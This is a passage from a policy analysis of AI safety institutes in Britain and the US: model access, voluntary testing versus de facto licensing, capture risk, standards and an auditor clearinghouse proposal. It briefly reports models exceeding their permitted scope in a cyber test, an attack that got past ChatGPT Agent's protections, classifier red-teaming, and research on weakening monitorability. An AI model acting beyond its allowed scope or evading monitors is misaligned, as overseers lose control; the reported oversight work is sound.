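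An institute's international work can still help it at home if its own government values that work. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. A government that closed it in 2027 would therefore damage its own G20 presidency. The Danish board had a similar reputation among foreign experts, but the Danish government had no plans that depended on the board. The British institute's protection lasts only as long as the prime minister wants to lead on AI, and the G20 presidency passes to another country after a year.

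## What AI institutes depend on and what they have changed

When the White House asked AI companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British institute, the institute had no legal means of getting them. OTA, by contrast, had a legal right to information from federal agencies, and its board had subpoena power, which can make people cooperate even when it isn't used. OTA also worked mostly with what others already knew, as in its review of lie detectors, so a single company could seldom stop a study by withholding information.

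An AI institute can test some models without permission. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough computers can run the models. An institute can also pay to use a released model. But the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so an institute needs the developer's consent to test one before release, when a warning is most useful.

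Testing also takes computing power and time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with soaring computing costs and the pace of new releases, and that some say they are getting far less time with each model. A developer can therefore provide the access it promised but leave too little time for a thorough test.

Staff are scarce too, and an institute with too few specialists has to rely more on what developers tell it about their models. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that the Commerce Department's existing structures cannot provide the necessary talent, and proposes a federally funded research centre that could recruit from the same pools as industry. The British institute has eased the problem with its pay allowance.

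### How access works

The US centre gets access to models through voluntary agreements. The first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, covered their major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

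| Arrangement | When the government can test | Who sees the results | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre's agreements | Before and after release | The centre and the company | No legal penalty |
| US framework of 2026 | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Security agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No penalty in the order |
| UK institute's agreements | Before and after release | The institute and the company; ministers can stop publication | No legal penalty and no duty to tell Parliament |
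| EU AI Act | When the Commission orders an evaluation | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Possible fine |

European rules also help evaluators outside government. Under the EU's code of practice, companies whose models could pose systemic risks have to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

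Voluntary access has allowed a good deal of testing. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, but that number doesn't show what developers held back. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the government defines the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short.

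### Voluntary testing or licensing?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the NSA's director decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

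The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, and the partners would use the model early to make critical infrastructure more secure. The 30 days therefore come before this limited release, although some accounts say they come before the public one. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

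The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nevertheless argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. He points first to the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but thinks that together they do.

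This complaint comes from the right as well as the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also describes the order as a de facto preapproval regime. OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

Others read the order literally. CSIS expected little practical change, since the main developers were already sharing their models. On 8 June the legal forum Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully impose licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Four days later the administration acted against Anthropic under export control law, which the order does not mention. That law gave the government a way to withdraw a particular model, but nobody knows whether courts would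 let the government use it as a general licensing system.

An American company doesn't legally need a licence to release a model, but one that has watched a competitor lose its two best products may not feel free to refuse a request. Conner's two main examples are good evidence of this government pressure, but they come from June and the administration reportedly didn't finish the framework until August, so they reveal little about how the framework works. The Anthropic case also doesn't look like a simple punishment for refusing access, because the US centre had apparently tested one of the models days earlier. If so, sharing a model didn't protect the company, and others may conclude that they gain little by sharing theirs.

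The dispute is hard to settle because the framework is secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order does not require the agencies to disclose how they assess models. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question directly affects the British institute.

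Under a licensing law, the conditions would normally be public and a company could appeal. Conner wants Congress to write such a law, including a temporary power to restrict a model, mandatory disclosure and court review.

### Patrons or captors

OpenAI supplies models to both the American and the British institutes, and it has asked policymakers to give the American one more money and support. This creates a risk of capture, in which a body that is supposed to check an industry comes to serve it. Even without threats from a company, testers who need its next model early may soften a report on the last one, and managers who want a larger budget may avoid upsetting a supporter with influence in Congress. Companies may also favour a well-funded institute because it can only test, and may hope that its existence will make binding rules seem unnecessary.

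The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the British institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". This position is as easy to explain by the institute's legal status as by capture. The institute has no power to mandate anything, and if it began to campaign for such powers, it might lose both access and the support of ministers.

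The companies can also reasonably be counted as a constituency, which OTA lacked in 1995. They have legitimate reasons to want an institute, because it tests their products for free and can use secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that they cannot get elsewhere. If it closed, they would notice and complain to legislators. Chemical and oil companies helped pay for POST in its first years, when nobody in government would, and the office later continued without depending on them.

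OTA had to be fair because it served two rival parties. An institute that tests five competing developers has a similar incentive, because each would object if it went easier on the others. This protection is weaker when the developers' interests coincide, for instance if they all oppose mandatory testing. An institute supported only by the companies it tests also has a much narrower constituency than one also supported by their customers, insurers and critics.

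The best evidence that an institute has not been captured is a published finding that embarrasses one of its supporters. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the British institute had told it about a cyber test in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted scope. The test took place in simulated networks, and the institute reported the problem nine days after the test began. The US centre has paused its public reports, so there can be no similar evidence about most of its work. So far the White House has restricted what the centre publishes more visibly than any company has.

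### Changes to products

The clearest effects of the institutes are on particular products. In September 2025 the US centre's work led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The centre had found two new security flaws and built an attack that used them to get past the system's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Few of OTA's effects are this easy to trace to a specific finding.

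Anthropic's account is less specific. Before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the findings helped it strengthen its defences. This is plausible, but the company might have found some of the same weaknesses itself.

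Both accounts come from the companies, which benefit from appearing responsive and are less likely to disclose that they ignored a warning. The repairs also cost little compared with delaying a profitable model. The accounts are good evidence that institutes help companies fix security flaws, but they do not show that an institute can persuade a company to give up something valuable.

### Standards

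The institutes' influence on standards is at an earlier stage. Other national institutes already use the AI Security Institute's Inspect, but it is an evaluation tool rather than a rule about how companies should behave. The AI Security Institute released more of the tools behind its evaluations in June 2026.

The British institute's October paper sets out the practices the institute considers most urgent, which it hopes will later inform formal standards. After that summer's incidents, OpenAI promised to bring together institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to agree on safer ways to run high-risk tests. Neither effort has yet produced a binding standard.

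Six companies have promised the White House that they will have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An institute's research may influence these standards, but the companies will set them.

### Laws

No enacted law in Britain or the United States can yet be traced to an AI institute's test results. Bills that would give the US centre a budget or a legal basis suggest that legislators value it, but they do not show that its findings changed anyone's view of how to regulate AI. Conner attributes the June order to Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, not to a government test.

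Britain's plan to add incident reporting to its cybersecurity bill is a better candidate for a change the institute may have helped cause, because it followed an incident that the institute had reported. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents, so Britain might well have made the same plan without the institute. The plan is also not yet law.

On 2 December 2026 the British institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report on whether people can still catch AI agents that misbehave. Developers often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block a harmful step. The researchers used tests of models before release to track the properties that make monitoring possible, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

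This finding could matter for legislation, because a law that relied on companies monitoring their agents would protect people less if monitoring were getting harder. But the report was only days old in early December, and no change in a company's conduct or in a bill can be attributed to it. The AI institutes' lack of legislative influence so far is weak evidence that they will never have any, because the oldest are three years old and OTA's review of lie detectors came five years before the law that restricted their use.

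### A clearinghouse for auditors

Some of these problems would be smaller if neither the government nor the developers chose who tests a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes leaving the tests to private auditing firms under a new federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

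The main attraction is that an auditor would not depend on the company it had just examined for its next contract. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from the Commerce Department's NTIA, reports that respondents to a government consultation worried about this dependence. The six companies each recently promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but this does not solve the problem. The promises are voluntary and, as Stan notes, set no date for finishing the audits.

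Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body, funded by the leading developers, that would test the models they volunteered. Critics in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* object that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". The federation's plan answers part of that objection, since the clearinghouse would stand between the funders and the auditor.

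It is less convincing on independence from the government. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so it wants private firms to do the testing. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, so a president who could control its leadership could influence which auditors it accredited and which companies they examined, even if no official took part in the testing.

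Neutral assignment also requires enough good auditors to choose from. The 2024 consultation found too few qualified people and too little computing power and data, and more money would take years to change that. If only two or three firms could test the most advanced models, companies would soon know all of them, and the clearinghouse would have little choice. Accreditation is also difficult because the science is unsettled. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's methods and its independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. An official seal on a weak test might protect companies in this way by reassuring customers and courts.

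The opt-in fee is perhaps the largest weakness. A developer could stay out if it expected a bad result, or leave and stop paying if it received one. Because there are so few leading developers, losing one could remove a large share of the clearinghouse's income. Congress could make membership compulsory, but it would need the votes for a mandatory testing law, which no current bill has yet won.
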